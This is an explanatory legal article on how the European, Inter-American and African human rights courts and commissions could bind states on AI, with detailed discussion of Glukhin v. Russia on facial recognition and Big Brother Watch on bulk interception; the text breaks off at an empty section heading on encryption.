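# Regional human rights courts and commissions as a source of binding duties on AI

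## The three regional systems and how their decisions bind states

Regional human rights courts and commissions are international bodies that hear complaints against governments under a treaty covering one part of the world. Three regions have a working court. The European Court of Human Rights sits in Strasbourg, France, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in San José, Costa Rica, and the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights in Arusha, Tanzania. The Americas and Africa also each have a commission, which is older than the region's court. Most complaints go to the commission first, and they often go no further.

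Governments adopted the founding treaties in 1950, 1969 and 1981, with beatings in police cells, censorship and unfair trials in mind. None of the treaties mentions artificial intelligence, and by December 2025 the European Court had not decided a case about AI as such. Maria Pilar Llorens, writing that month in Verfassungsblog's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights Courts* (2025), thought such cases were only a matter of time. She argued that judges on these courts do not write AI rules, but many of the new rules refer to human rights norms, so courts affect what the rules permit when they interpret those norms. How much a court can affect the rules depends on membership, access and the legal force of its different decisions.

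### Europe

The European Convention on Human Rights mainly protects civil and political rights, such as life, liberty, fair trial, private life and free expression. Its parties are the 46 members of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union and includes non-EU states such as Britain, Turkey, Switzerland and Ukraine. Any person, company or non-governmental organisation (NGO) claiming that a party to the Convention has violated their rights can apply directly to the Court once the national courts have finished with the case. Applicants need not be citizens, and states can also sue each other. Since 1998, governments have had to accept individual complaints to stay in the Convention, which makes the European Court far easier to reach than the other two.

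Seven judges usually decide an important case, and a Grand Chamber of seventeen decides the most important ones. When the Court rules against a state, the Committee of Ministers, made up of representatives of all the member governments, supervises the state's response.

In May 2026 those governments restated the terms of the arrangement in the Chişinău Declaration, which the Council of Europe announced as a consensus of all 46. Most of the text concerns migration, but the opening paragraphs, reprinted in EIN's *New Council of Europe declaration clarifies ECHR interpretation*, cover the whole system. The ministers reaffirmed that states must obey final judgments in cases to which they are parties. They also accepted that the Court reads the Convention as a "living instrument", in the light of present-day conditions, so that it can apply to new problems. Without that doctrine, a treaty from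 1950 would have little bearing on software. The declaration is not binding, however, and the ministers put at least as much stress on the freedom of national authorities to find their own solutions.

### The Americas

In the Americas, the commission covers more states than the court. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights can examine any of the 35 members of the Organization of American States (OAS). The Inter-American Court of Human Rights can judge only those that have ratified the American Convention on Human Rights and also accepted the Court's power to decide disputes. The Court's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists twenty such states, including Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Colombia and Chile. Venezuela, which is not among the twenty, renounced the Convention in September 2012, and litigants still dispute whether the Court can hear cases about later events there.

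Individuals cannot take a case directly to the Inter-American Court. They petition the Commission, or another person or an NGO petitions for them. If the Commission finds a violation, it sends the state a report with recommendations. If the state does not act on them, the Commission may refer the case to the Court, which otherwise hears only cases that states bring. Once the case is before the Court, the victims argue for themselves, with their own lawyers and evidence. The judgment cannot be appealed. The Court itself monitors whether the state complies, while in Europe a committee of governments does this.

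The Court can also order provisional measures (its name for interim measures) before it has judged a case. It does so only when a situation is extremely grave, urgent and likely to cause irreparable harm. The Commission can request these measures even before it has sent the Court a case.

### Africa

Nearly every African state has ratified the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, but very few let their residents bring cases to the court that enforces it. According to Amnesty International's *20 Years of the African Court* (2026), 54 of the African Union's 55 members are parties to the Charter, all but Morocco. A separate protocol established the Court, and 34 states have joined it. Under Article 34(6) of the protocol, individuals and NGOs with observer status at the African Commission can file complaints against a state only if it has also deposited a declaration accepting them.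 Twelve states have made this declaration, and five have withdrawn it: Rwanda in 2016, Tanzania in 2019, Benin and Côte d'Ivoire in 2020, and Tunisia in 2025. All five objected to the Court's decisions or to the cases it had agreed to hear.

Only Burkina Faso, Gambia, Ghana, Guinea-Bissau, Malawi, Mali and Niger still let individuals bring cases directly to the African Court in Arusha. The continent's largest economies are not among them. Egypt and Ethiopia have not joined the court's protocol, while South Africa, Nigeria and Algeria have joined it but have not made the declaration that allows such cases. Someone in Lagos or Johannesburg with a complaint about a government's use of AI therefore cannot take it directly to the court.

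Lawyers disagree about whether states must make the declaration. Amnesty International reads the protocol's wording, that a state "shall make a declaration", as a duty without a deadline. *The folly of asking states to voluntarily submit to a higher power* (Tardzenyuy, 2026) treats the declaration as optional. So did the Court when Rwanda withdrew its declaration, ruling that a state may withdraw on one year's notice and that pending cases continue. Amnesty's reading fits the text better, since the equivalent clause for the Inter-American Court uses "may". But the Court's ruling stands, and states have acted on it.

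Everyone else must go to the African Commission, which has been based in Banjul, Gambia, since shortly after its inauguration in 1987. According to a statement by Tunisian and international groups, carried by allAfrica, from March 2026 people in Tunisia could still complain to the Commission, which issues recommendations and may itself pass a case to the Court. The Commission has seldom done so. Amnesty International found three referrals, all between 2011 and 2013, though the Commission and the Court agreed guidelines on transfers in 2025. The Court's case law is uneven as a result of this limited access. In twenty years it has ruled on the merits of cases against only eleven states, and Tanzania accounts for more than twice as many of those cases as all the others together.

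| | Europe | Americas | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main treaty | European Convention (1950) | American Convention (1969) | African Charter (1981) |
| States the court can judge | 46 | 20 of 35 OAS members | 34 of 55 African Union members |
| Who can take a case to the court | Individuals, groups, NGOs, companies, states | The Commission, states | The Commission, states, African intergovernmental bodies; individuals and NGOs against seven states only |
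| Commission | None | Hears petitions against any OAS member | Hears complaints against the 54 parties to the Charter |
| Who can ask for an advisory opinion | Highest courts of states that accepted Protocol 16; the Committee of Ministers on narrow points | Any OAS state, OAS organs | Any African Union state, its organs, African organisations it recognises |

### Judgments, opinions and recommendations

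A contentious judgment is a ruling in a dispute against a state, and it legally binds that state. The European Court mostly declares that a violation occurred, awards money, and lets the state choose how to remedy the violation, under the supervision of the Committee of Ministers. The Inter-American and African courts more often specify the remedy, such as amending a particular law.

An advisory opinion is a court's answer to a legal question from a body entitled to ask, with no defendant. It is not binding in the way a judgment is, but it can cover a whole subject, while a judgment has to stay close to the facts of one applicant's case. The rules on who may ask therefore matter for a subject as wide as AI. In the Americas a single OAS member can request an opinion, even if it never ratified the Convention, though the Court can decline. *The Advisory Function of the Inter-American Court of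 Human Rights* (Benz, 2024) discusses six requests that the Court turned away. In Africa any member of the African Union can ask, but NGOs can ask only if they have observer status with the Union's Executive Council or a formal memorandum with the Union. Amnesty International criticises this reading of the rules as needlessly strict, and it may help explain why the African Court has issued just four opinions.

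A general opinion on what states must do about AI is hardest to get in Europe, where no body is clearly able to request one. Protocol 16, in force since 2018, lets the highest courts of the states that accepted it ask the European Court of Human Rights for advisory opinions, but only about a case already before them. The Committee of Ministers can also request opinions, but not on the content or scope of the Convention's rights, which a general question about AI would concern.

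After examining a complaint, a commission reports whether it thinks the state broke its obligations and recommends what the state should do. The Inter-American Court has said that states that ratified the American Convention must make a good-faith effort to follow these recommendations. Still, a state that ignores one has not disobeyed a court. In the Americas, the main pressure to comply comes from the chance that the Commission will refer the case to the Court, which it cannot do if the Court has no jurisdiction over the state.

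### How a ruling reaches states that were not in the case

A judgment binds the losing state, but in practice it also has interpretive authority for states that were not party to the case. Without that authority, settling one question across Europe would take forty-six separate cases. Lawyers call this effect *res interpretata*, "the matter interpreted", to distinguish it from *res judicata*, the matter decided between the parties.

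European practice treats this weight as strong but short of binding. *Embedding regional human rights in adverse times* (Viljoen, 2025) describes a consensus that national courts should follow Strasbourg's reading of the Convention but may depart from it if they give detailed reasons. The paper's example is a 1981 case from Northern Ireland, in which the European Court held that a state may not criminalise sex between consenting men. Ireland and Cyprus kept similar laws, lost near-identical cases of their own, and reformed more than a decade after the original ruling. If the European Court ruled against one government's AI system, careful governments would probably adjust their own systems, while others would wait until they were sued.

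The Inter-American Court asks for much more. Under its doctrine of conventionality control, national judges must check domestic law against the American Convention as that Court interprets it. A Mexican judge applying a statute on police databases, for example, must first try to read it in a way that fits the Convention and the Court's case law, including cases against other countries. If no such reading is possible, she must strike the statute down or decline to apply it, so far as her powers under national law allow, even if neither side raised the point. The Court has since extended the duty to all public authorities, including legislators. Critics call this a top-down doctrine that lets a distant court override elected parliaments. Viljoen notes the reply that the doctrine makes national judges the first to apply the Convention, which leaves less for the regional court to do.

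In a 2014 opinion the Court extended conventionality control to its advisory opinions. Benz reports that courts in Costa Rica, Ecuador and Peru have treated those opinions as binding, at least within their own countries, while scholars remain divided. During Costa Rica's 2018 election campaign, the Court published an opinion, requested by the Costa Rican government, that same-sex couples must be able to marry. The opinion helped Fabricio Alvarado Muñoz, an evangelical candidate from a small party who threatened to take the country out of the Convention, win the first round. He lost the run-off. Although the opinion had no defendant, the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court applied it, and same-sex marriage became lawful in 2020.

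Whether *res interpretata* applies in Africa is an open question, since neither the African Court nor any African Union body has taken a position on it, as Viljoen acknowledges. He argues that the 34 states party to the Court's protocol should treat its judgments as highly persuasive, because they promised to give effect to the Charter and gave the Court the job of interpreting it. He finds the Inter-American model attractive in principle but unrealistic for African institutions. His argument is a scholar's proposal, and he finds that national courts have so far made limited use of the Court's case law.

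### What a state owes, and when a court will look

Human rights treaties bind states, not companies, so a duty on an AI company can arise only through a state's duty to regulate it. Lawyers call this a positive obligation, which means the state must act to protect a right, including against private parties. In 2023, for example, the African Court held Côte d'Ivoire responsible for failing to protect people in Abidjan from toxic waste that a private company's ship, the Probo Koala, had brought there. The usual standard is due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent harm it knows or should know about. A state may meet this standard even if the harm still happens.

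States have some discretion in how they protect a right. The European Court calls this discretion the margin of appreciation, and it is wider where European countries disagree or where the issue is technically or morally contested. In *Evans v. United Kingdom* (2007), the Court accepted a British rule that let a man withdraw consent to the use of frozen embryos he had created with his former partner, because European countries had settled the point in different ways. National security also widens the margin, as the ministers at Chişinău repeated. This makes it harder to challenge an intelligence agency's AI system on the ground that a better design was available.

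This follows from the broader principle of subsidiarity, under which states protect rights first and the regional court reviews afterwards. If a German court has carefully weighed a newspaper's freedom against a celebrity's privacy, using the criteria from the European Court's case law, that Court will need strong reasons to substitute its own view. It would show similar respect to an AI law that a parliament had debated properly and national judges had already tested.

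Subsidiarity also has a procedural rule, exhaustion of domestic remedies, which normally requires a person to use the courts at home before going to a regional body. A job applicant rejected by a public employer's screening software, for example, would first have to sue, and appeal, in her own country. The rule does not apply when the national remedy does not exist or does not work. Amnesty International found that 111 of the 363 complaints the African Court received in its first twenty years failed before the judges reached the merits, close to half of them because the applicant had not exhausted domestic remedies.

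The European Court also requires victim status, meaning that the violation must personally affect the applicant. A campaigner who objects to a police face database but has no reason to think she is in it will ordinarily fail. The inter-American and African systems have looser rules on who may file. A petitioner to the Inter-American Commission can act for someone else, although the Commission expects identifiable victims, and African bodies accept public-interest cases from NGOs. The African rule is by far the most convenient for challenging AI systems whose effects are spread thinly across millions of people, but fewer people can reach the African system directly than either of the others.

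### Who is outside

The United States signed the American Convention in 1977 but never ratified it, and Canada never signed. Neither has accepted the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction, but both belong to the Organization of American States, so the Inter-American Commission can review them under the 1948 American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man. The Commission does so regularly, and its 2025 report listed the United States among the countries whose cases it was still monitoring. The United States maintains that the Declaration creates no binding obligations and does not accept a 1989 advisory opinion in which the Inter-American Court concluded that it does. A petition against the United States over AI could lead to a recommendation from the Commission but not to a judgment from the Court.

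The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on 16 September. The European Court can still judge what Russia did before that date. China belongs to no regional human rights system, and no regional human rights court covers India, Japan or South Korea. The Arab League adopted a statute for an Arab human rights court in 2014, but too few states ratified it for the court to open. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has a human rights commission, but it cannot decide complaints. No regional court's judgments bind the United States or China, whose companies build most of the leading AI models.

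More states could leave. Peru, which has lost more than sixty cases at the Inter-American Court, elected Keiko Fujimori president in 2026. *Keiko Fujimori llega a la presidencia con la Corte IDH como adversaria* (Muñoz, 2026) described the Court as her declared adversary. In August her justice minister told Panamericana Televisión (*Ministro Ernesto Álvarez*, 2026) that the cabinet had not discussed withdrawal, and that he saw a golden opportunity to negotiate a deep reform of the Inter-American system.

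## Facial recognition in the Moscow metro: Glukhin v. Russia

The European Court of Human Rights has come closest to ruling on AI in *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), which concerned a man who carried a cardboard figure on the Moscow metro. Seven judges decided the case unanimously. Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez, in *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*, describe it as the first judgment on whether facial recognition is compatible with human rights. It binds only Russia, but it has interpretive authority for the 46 states still in the Convention. The judges' own reasoning never mentions artificial intelligence. They treated the software as another way of processing personal data and applied rules the Court had already developed for fingerprints, DNA and police files.

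### The cardboard figure and the fine

In August 2019 Russian police arrested Konstantin Kotov, a political activist, for repeatedly breaking the rules on public events. Eleven days later Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Kotov, with a banner saying that Kotov faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Photographs and a video appeared on a public Telegram channel. The metro police's anti-extremism unit found them the next day while monitoring the internet, and within two days it had Glukhin's name and home address. Its officers also collected camera footage from stations he had passed through. On 30 August they went to his home while he was out, then arrested him at a metro station about an hour later. By his account, they told him that the metro's facial recognition cameras had identified him.

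Russian law lets a person demonstrate alone without telling the authorities in advance, unless they use a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow district court decided that Glukhin's cardboard figure was such an object because it had a prop. It fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283), the largest fine the law allowed. The appeal court upheld the conviction and considered the protest's peacefulness irrelevant.

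The European Court dealt with the conviction first, under Article 10 of the Convention, which protects freedom of expression. Glukhin had expressed an opinion on a matter of public interest, and states have little room to restrict such expression. The judges doubted that anyone could have foreseen how the rule about objects would apply to a piece of cardboard, but they did not base their decision on that. Glukhin had not blocked traffic, damaged anything or endangered anyone, and the Russian courts had given no reason for punishing him except that he had broken the rule. The Court found this reason insufficient and held that Russia had violated Article 10.

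### Proof without a log

Glukhin also complained under Article 8, which protects private life, that the police had used facial recognition on him. He could not prove it, because nothing in the Russian law before the Court required the police to record their use of the technology or to show such a record to the person concerned. The police report attributed the identification to "operational-search activities" without explaining them. When he challenged these activities on appeal, the Moscow court dismissed his argument in a few lines.

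The judges therefore relied on circumstantial evidence. Nothing in the Telegram images revealed Glukhin's identity, yet the police had identified him in less than two days and never explained how. OVD-Info, an independent Russian human rights media project, had described many cases in which police seemed to have used facial recognition to identify protesters without mentioning it in the paperwork. The Court had also specifically asked the Russian government, which was still taking part in the case, about facial recognition. The government defended the measures as lawful but neither confirmed nor denied that the police had used the software.

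The Court based its finding about the arrest at the station on Glukhin's account of what the officers had told him and on the government's legal argument. The government had cited a decree that required the metro to have cameras able to identify "target persons", and the judges read this as an implicit admission that police had used live cameras to find him.

This second inference is weaker because the police already knew his name and address by then and, according to the city's mayor, the live system was still being tested in 2019. According to the summary that the European Court of Human Rights sent to Russia, *Glukhin v. Russia* (2021), the police told him that he was on the wanted list. The government replied that he was not. If that is true, it is unclear what the cameras were matching his face against. The Court did not pursue the point.

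The Court's approach to proof may be the most important part of the case for AI. A person flagged by an algorithm for a fraud check usually cannot see the system, and the agency that runs it holds any records. If the Court insisted on direct proof, a government could defeat most complaints by keeping no logs. After *Glukhin*, an unexplained result, public evidence of a practice and the lack of a clear denial can together be enough proof.

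However, the judges confined the finding to "the particular circumstances of the case", and a government that offers a plausible alternative explanation will be much harder to win against. Identifying a stranger in a video within two days calls for some explanation, but a visa refusal that software recommended may look exactly like one that an officer decided alone. Even a successful inference shows only that the police used a system, not how accurate it was.

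### The Article 8 test

After accepting that the police had used facial recognition, the Court found that they had interfered with Glukhin's private life, even though he had been in a public place. Under its case law, a systematic or permanent record of a public place can interfere with private life, while a camera that watches a street without recording does not. The Court had already held in *Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* (2020) that police interfere with private life when they store photographs to which they could apply facial recognition, and the Russian police had gone further by using it.

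An interference breaches Article 8 unless it has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and is "necessary in a democratic society". Russia cited four laws, but the Court rejected one, the Operational-Search Activities Act, because it covered only crimes and Glukhin's offence was administrative. The others gave the police general powers to gather evidence and provided for the cameras, so the measures had some legal basis.

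The Court also had "strong doubts" that Russian law met the Convention's requirement that laws be clear and limit what officials can do. The law allowed the police to process biometric data "in connection with the administration of justice", which seemed to cover any court proceedings. It did not limit the purposes of facial recognition or whom the police could target, and the government pointed to no procedural safeguards.

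The Court called detailed rules and strong safeguards "essential" for facial recognition. Its criticisms of Russian law, together with its general rules on personal data, give a fair idea of what it expects:

- limits on the situations, the purposes and the people for which the police may use the technology, with special rules for sensitive data
- a procedure for authorising its use
- rules on how the police examine, use and store the results, how long they keep them, who else may see them and when they must destroy them
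- supervision, and a remedy for people who object

The Court never formally held that Russian law failed the lawfulness requirement. It examined lawfulness together with necessity, and based the violation on necessity. A government defending its own system could therefore argue that the safeguards were not essential to the result. But the Council of Europe's *Privacy and data protection*, a handbook page on AI in law enforcement, restates them as a general standard, and a national judge would probably treat them the same way.

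The Court assumed without deciding that the police had a legitimate aim, the prevention of crime. On necessity, it first considered how intrusive the measures were, distinguishing between retrospective and live facial recognition. In retrospective use, police compare an existing image, such as the Telegram video, with a database. In live use, cameras scan the faces of passers-by and compare them with a watch list, so the system processes the faces of many people whom nobody suspects. The judges found both uses "particularly intrusive" and required a high level of justification for each, with the highest level and stronger safeguards for live use.

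The state could point only to a minor offence to justify the searches. The data also revealed Glukhin's political opinions, which the Court protects more strictly than ordinary personal data, and the judges thought that using facial recognition on peaceful protesters could deter others from protesting. Even the retrospective search did not meet a "pressing social need", and the live search was even harder to justify.

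Readers disagree about how far the judgment goes. Cocito (2024) takes it to mean that blanket use of facial recognition to identify protesters violates their rights unless there are detailed rules and adequate safeguards. The Court's conclusion looks stricter than that, since better rules would not have made Glukhin's offence any more serious. But the judges did not go as far as a ban. They quoted, without adopting, a recommendation by the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights that states should never use facial recognition to identify peaceful protesters. Police who search footage of a peaceful march for the suspect in a stabbing could still argue that they had a pressing need.

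The Court awarded Glukhin €9,800 of the €15,000 he had asked for in damages, plus €6,400 in costs. The Russian government had not communicated with the Court since March 2022.

### S. and Marper and the pioneer's responsibility

Much of the Article 8 reasoning comes from an older British case about DNA. In 2001, police in Sheffield arrested S., a child suspected of attempted robbery, and Michael Marper, suspected of harassing his partner, and took their fingerprints and DNA samples. S. was acquitted and the case against Marper was dropped, but English law let the police keep the material indefinitely. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that keeping it violated Article 8.

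The government had good evidence. By September 2005 the national database held 181,000 DNA profiles that people could have had destroyed under the law before 2001. Of these, 8,251 had matched traces from crime scenes, including those of 109 murders and 116 rapes. The judges accepted that the larger database had helped to detect crime, but objected that the figures did not show how many matches had led to convictions, or that the police needed to keep everyone's DNA indefinitely to get them. Their main objection was to the "blanket and indiscriminate" power to keep the material whatever the suspect's age and however trivial the alleged offence, without independent review.

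The government also argued that Britain was ahead of other countries in using DNA, so their stricter rules were a poor comparison. The Court rejected this argument because most other states with DNA databases had set limits, and this strong consensus narrowed Britain's margin of appreciation. It added that a state claiming "a pioneer role" in new technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance between the benefits and private life.

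That sentence appeals to anyone who wants the European Court of Human Rights to be strict about AI, because it stops a government from treating its head start as a reason for lighter review. *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a background paper for judges by the Court's Registry, its permanent staff, opens with the sentence but does not bind the Court. The sentence is also about how to weigh competing interests, and it creates no separate duty to make a technology safe. In *Glukhin*, the judges repeated a warning from the same paragraph against using modern techniques "at any cost", but left out the pioneer's responsibility, even though Moscow had fitted all of its roughly 175,000 cameras with live facial recognition by September 2020.

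Later cases show that the Court did not reject police databases as such. The European Court of Human Rights' factsheet *New technologies* (2024) summarises several. France could keep convicted rapists on a sex offender register for up to thirty years, because the period was proportionate and access was restricted. But France violated Article 8 by keeping the fingerprints of a man it had investigated for stealing books and never convicted, and Russia violated it by tracking a human rights activist's journeys through a database that operated under an unpublished order. A secret watch list for a government's cameras would probably be hard to defend under the Russian ruling.

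### What the Court left open

The European Court of Human Rights expressly declined to decide whether facial recognition can be justified in general, and considered only whether its use on Glukhin was justified. It had taken the same approach to DNA in *S. and Marper*. Cocito criticises the judges for avoiding the question of whether the technology itself is compatible with human rights. ARTICLE 19, a free expression group that intervened in the case, welcomed the ruling in its 2023 statement *European Court of Human Rights* but wants a moratorium on all biometric technologies.

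The narrow ruling in Glukhin leaves national courts room to approve systems with better rules than Moscow's. On 21 April 2026 two judges of the English High Court upheld the September 2024 live facial recognition policy of London's Metropolitan Police. According to the New Law Journal, they found that it was "in accordance with the law" under Article 8 and met the equivalent requirement for free expression and assembly. The judgment does not bind the Strasbourg court, which could still find the rules too loose.

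Accuracy and bias did not arise in *Glukhin*, because the software, if the police used it, had found the right man. By contrast, the New Law Journal's *High Court backs Met Police use of facial recognition* (2026) traces the London case to a Black community volunteer whom the software wrongly identified. In 2021 a Council of Europe committee recommended that laws on facial recognition set a minimum accuracy for the algorithm and allow for audits. The Court quoted this guidance in *Glukhin*, but its own list of safeguards does not cover error rates. Someone whom a system misidentifies could complain of an unjustified interference, but no European judgment has yet settled how accurate the software must be.

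The Court also did not consider the companies that supply the software. A state is responsible for how its police use a product, whoever made it. That would cover the practice described in Biometric Update's *French police use of real-time facial recognition comes under scrutiny*, in which French officers reportedly photograph people during identity checks and use software from Cognitec, a German company, to match the photos against a criminal records database. French law does not allow such checks. *Glukhin* concerned only the conduct of the police, so it did not address whether a state also has a positive obligation to regulate how companies build and sell such products.

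### Cases since Glukhin

The Court does not seem to have ruled on facial recognition since *Glukhin*. In November 2024 its Registry wrote that the Court had not yet dealt with a significant number of cases on the impact of AI, and the facial recognition case it cited was *Glukhin*. None of the fifty most recent entries in *Article 8*, the Court's list of notable rulings on private life, concerns facial recognition or automated decisions. Those entries run from January 2025 to 5 November 2026. The closest concern other kinds of data, such as Italian tax inspectors' access to bank records and a Bulgarian security agency's refusal to disclose whether it held information on the applicants. The list is a selection of decided cases, so it would not include a pending complaint.

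Other European bodies have been more active, under different laws. On 19 March 2026 the European Union's Court of Justice, which is separate from the Strasbourg court, found French rules on collecting suspects' fingerprints and photographs disproportionate, as EDRi's *The Court of Justice of the European Union condemns France's police profiling* (2026) reports. Austria's data protection authority ruled that retrospective facial matching by the police was unlawful. The digital rights group epicenter.works expects the interior ministry to fight that decision up to the highest court, according to its *Austrian data protection authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*.

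Georgia, a party to the Convention, seems the most likely source of a second case like *Glukhin*. According to the Democracy Research Institute's *Biometric Surveillance and Tracking in Georgia* (2026), the interior ministry was running 9,822 cameras in April 2026, after two years of mass arrests of protesters, and had linked them to software that can match faces against government databases in real time. AlgorithmWatch's *Seen and Silenced* describes a woman in Tbilisi who had to crowdfund the money for a fine and then largely stopped protesting, the deterrent effect that concerned the judges in *Glukhin*. Protesters like her would have to exhaust their remedies in Georgia before the Court could hear their cases. The Social Justice Center, a Georgian organisation, complains that the country's data protection service failed to investigate cameras properly after the authorities had taken them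 down.

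## Mass surveillance and encryption: Big Brother Watch, Podchasov and related European rulings

The European Court of Human Rights has set out its most detailed rules on automated searching in cases about intercepted messages. The leading case is *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), in which the Grand Chamber examined how British intelligence agencies copied and searched internet traffic. Campaign groups and journalists brought the three joined cases after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about American and British surveillance in 2013. Access Now, a digital rights group that intervened, argued that machine learning had made large collections of data more invasive. The judges did not address this argument and wrote their rules for search terms and human analysts.

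### From the cable to the analyst

An agency that intercepts in bulk copies the traffic on a cable and then looks for suspects, whereas police who tap a phone start with a suspect. The Court described four stages of bulk interception, though it noted that they can overlap or come in a different order.

The agency first collects traffic from the cables it has chosen. Most of this traffic belongs to people of no interest to it, and it may discard some types of message immediately. Computers then search the rest using selectors, the terms that determine which messages an analyst may read. A "strong" selector, such as an email address, points to one person, while complex queries match patterns that are not tied to a known individual. An analyst then examines the selected messages. Finally, the agency stores what it wants, writes reports and sometimes passes material to other agencies at home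 or abroad.

Britain intercepted communications in bulk under section 8(4) of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. If computers checked a message only against strong selectors and found no match, they deleted it immediately. If they also had to run complex queries, they kept it for a few days. Matches went into an index, and before opening one, an analyst had to record why doing so was necessary and proportionate. The agencies normally deleted selected messages after a few months.

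The British government argued that no meaningful interference with privacy took place until the agency selected a message for examination. In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), which the Grand Chamber decided on the same day as *Big Brother Watch*, Sweden went further and argued that the earlier stages did not interfere with anyone's rights at all.

The Court disagreed with both. Merely storing information about someone's private life interferes with it, even if the information is in a code only a computer can read, so Article 8 applies from collection onwards. The interference is slight if an agency collects messages and immediately discards them. It grows as the agency narrows the unread traffic down to particular people, and safeguards are needed most at the end, when the agency analyses information about one person or an analyst reads what that person wrote.

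Agencies also collect communications data, which show who contacted whom, when, from where and on what device. The judges were not persuaded by governments' long-standing view that these data are less sensitive than the messages themselves, because an agency that holds them in bulk can map a person's friendships, movements and browsing. They required the same safeguards for both, though the legal rules need not be identical.

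### The eight matters

For ordinary wiretaps, the Court had already required national law to define six things, including the offences that justify a tap and the categories of people whom the police may listen to. It had also asked for reasonable suspicion. The Grand Chamber thought that these requirements suited bulk interception badly, since agencies use it to find threats they do not yet know about. It decided instead to examine whether national law clearly defines eight matters:

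1. the grounds on which the state may authorise bulk interception
2. the circumstances in which an agency may intercept a person's communications
3. the procedure for granting authorisation
4. the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material
5. the precautions for passing it to others
6. the limits on how long interception lasts and how long the agency stores the material, and when it must destroy it
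7. supervision by an independent authority with powers to deal with breaches
8. independent review afterwards, by a body that also has such powers

The list mostly names the topics a law must cover, and the main requirements come from what the Court called "end-to-end safeguards". The state must assess at each stage whether the measure is necessary and proportionate. A body independent of the executive, though not necessarily a court, must authorise the operation at the outset, knowing its purpose, the cables or routes involved and at least the categories of selectors. Another independent body must supervise the operation, and the agency must keep detailed records to make that supervision possible.

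Searches for a particular person require further safeguards. The agency must record why it needs each strong selector linked to an identifiable individual, and someone other than the person asking, who may work for the same agency, must check the reasons before the search. Anyone who suspects that an agency has intercepted their messages must be able to complain to an independent body that can order the agency to stop and to destroy the data. The agency does not have to notify its targets if people can complain without having been notified.

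The judges make a "global assessment" of the eight matters, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Britain, for instance, could authorise interception on fairly broad grounds, including some kinds of economic interest, if its other safeguards were strong enough.

### Where Britain and Sweden fell short

Britain's interception system was weakest at the authorisation stage. A government minister issued the warrants, so nobody outside the executive authorised the interception. Warrant applications did not even list the categories of selectors. Analysts could search for an identifiable person without anyone else's prior approval, as long as they chose a reason from a drop-down menu and added an explanation. A certificate was supposed to limit what analysts could read, but its wording, such as material "providing intelligence on terrorism", was too general to restrict much.

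The checks later in the process were much better. An independent commissioner, who had to be a former senior judge, had inspectors who examined 970 warrants in 2016, equal to 61% of those in force at the end of that year. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, could see secret documents, quash warrants and order agencies to destroy records. The European Court of Human Rights praised both, but held unanimously that the regime violated Article 8 because these checks could not make up for the defects at the start of the process. It also found a violation of free expression, since the rules did not adequately protect journalists' confidential material. By then Britain had passed a new Act, which the Court did not review.

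Sweden lost at the European Court of Human Rights by 15 votes to 2, according to the Court's press release, *Insufficient safeguards in bulk signals-intelligence gathering risked arbitrariness and abuse* (2021). Swedish law already provided for prior authorisation of categories of selectors, which Britain had called impractical, but the Court found weaknesses at later stages. The law had no clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data, and no duty to consider people's privacy before sending intelligence to foreign partners. IRIS Merlin, a legal newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory, also lists the lack of an effective review after the fact. A smaller panel of the Court had found no violation in the same law a few years earlier.

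### The charge of normalising mass surveillance

The legal scholar Marko Milanovic called the two rulings a "grand normalization" of mass surveillance, a phrase the case note *Big Brother Watch v. UK (Eur. Ct. H.R. Grand Chamber)* (2022) takes up. Some of the judges had a similar complaint. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque of Portugal voted with the majority against Britain but rejected the core of the majority's reasoning. In his view, a state that intercepts communications without suspicion treats everyone as a potential suspect. He would have allowed bulk interception only with a judge's approval, and only to find messages to and from a person whom the agency reasonably suspects.

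He also thought the majority had ignored European practice. By his count, drawn from the Court's own research, 23 European states explicitly or implicitly prohibit untargeted bulk interception, while only seven Council of Europe members operate it. In *S. and Marper*, the Court had given Britain less freedom to keep DNA because of a strong consensus among states. Here the judges accepted a practice that only a minority of states follow, while admitting they had limited information about how the systems worked.

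Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak made a narrower argument in a separate opinion. They agreed that Britain had violated Article 8 but thought that a state lacking even one minimum safeguard should lose, however strong its other safeguards are. They objected that nobody had explained how agencies decide which messages to discard. They also doubted that a colleague of the person requesting a search could judge the request fairly, and wanted a judge to approve searches for identified individuals.

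The majority held that the Convention does not prohibit bulk interception. The Court had accepted it in principle in two earlier cases, against Germany and Britain, and the threats had grown since then. The Court cited terrorism, cyberattacks and the sexual exploitation of children, often carried out by international networks that know how to avoid detection. It also relied on Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who had seen secret evidence and concluded that no alternative would be enough. States therefore have a wide margin of appreciation in deciding whether to intercept in bulk, and a narrower one in how they run the system.

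The critics seem right about the effect on future cases. A government at Strasbourg no longer has to justify having a bulk interception system, only the rules that govern it, and a government that adds AI to an existing system would start from the same position. The critics are less convincing on the global assessment, at least so far. Britain had a supervisor and a tribunal that the Court considered effective, but it still lost because it had no independent authorisation. It is harder to say whether a state with a weak supervisor and a strong authorising body would also lose.

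The majority was most lenient about foreign intelligence, finding by twelve votes to five that Britain's arrangements for receiving material intercepted by other countries' agencies involved no violation. Pinto de Albuquerque gave the example of a Twitter message from one Londoner to another that travels through a server in the United States. An independent body must have authorised the operation if GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, intercepts the message as it leaves the country, but not if the NSA intercepts it at the other end of the cable and gives GCHQ a copy. This may matter a good deal for AI, since a government could receive a list of suspects produced by an ally's model without running the model itself.

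### Encryption and compulsory storage

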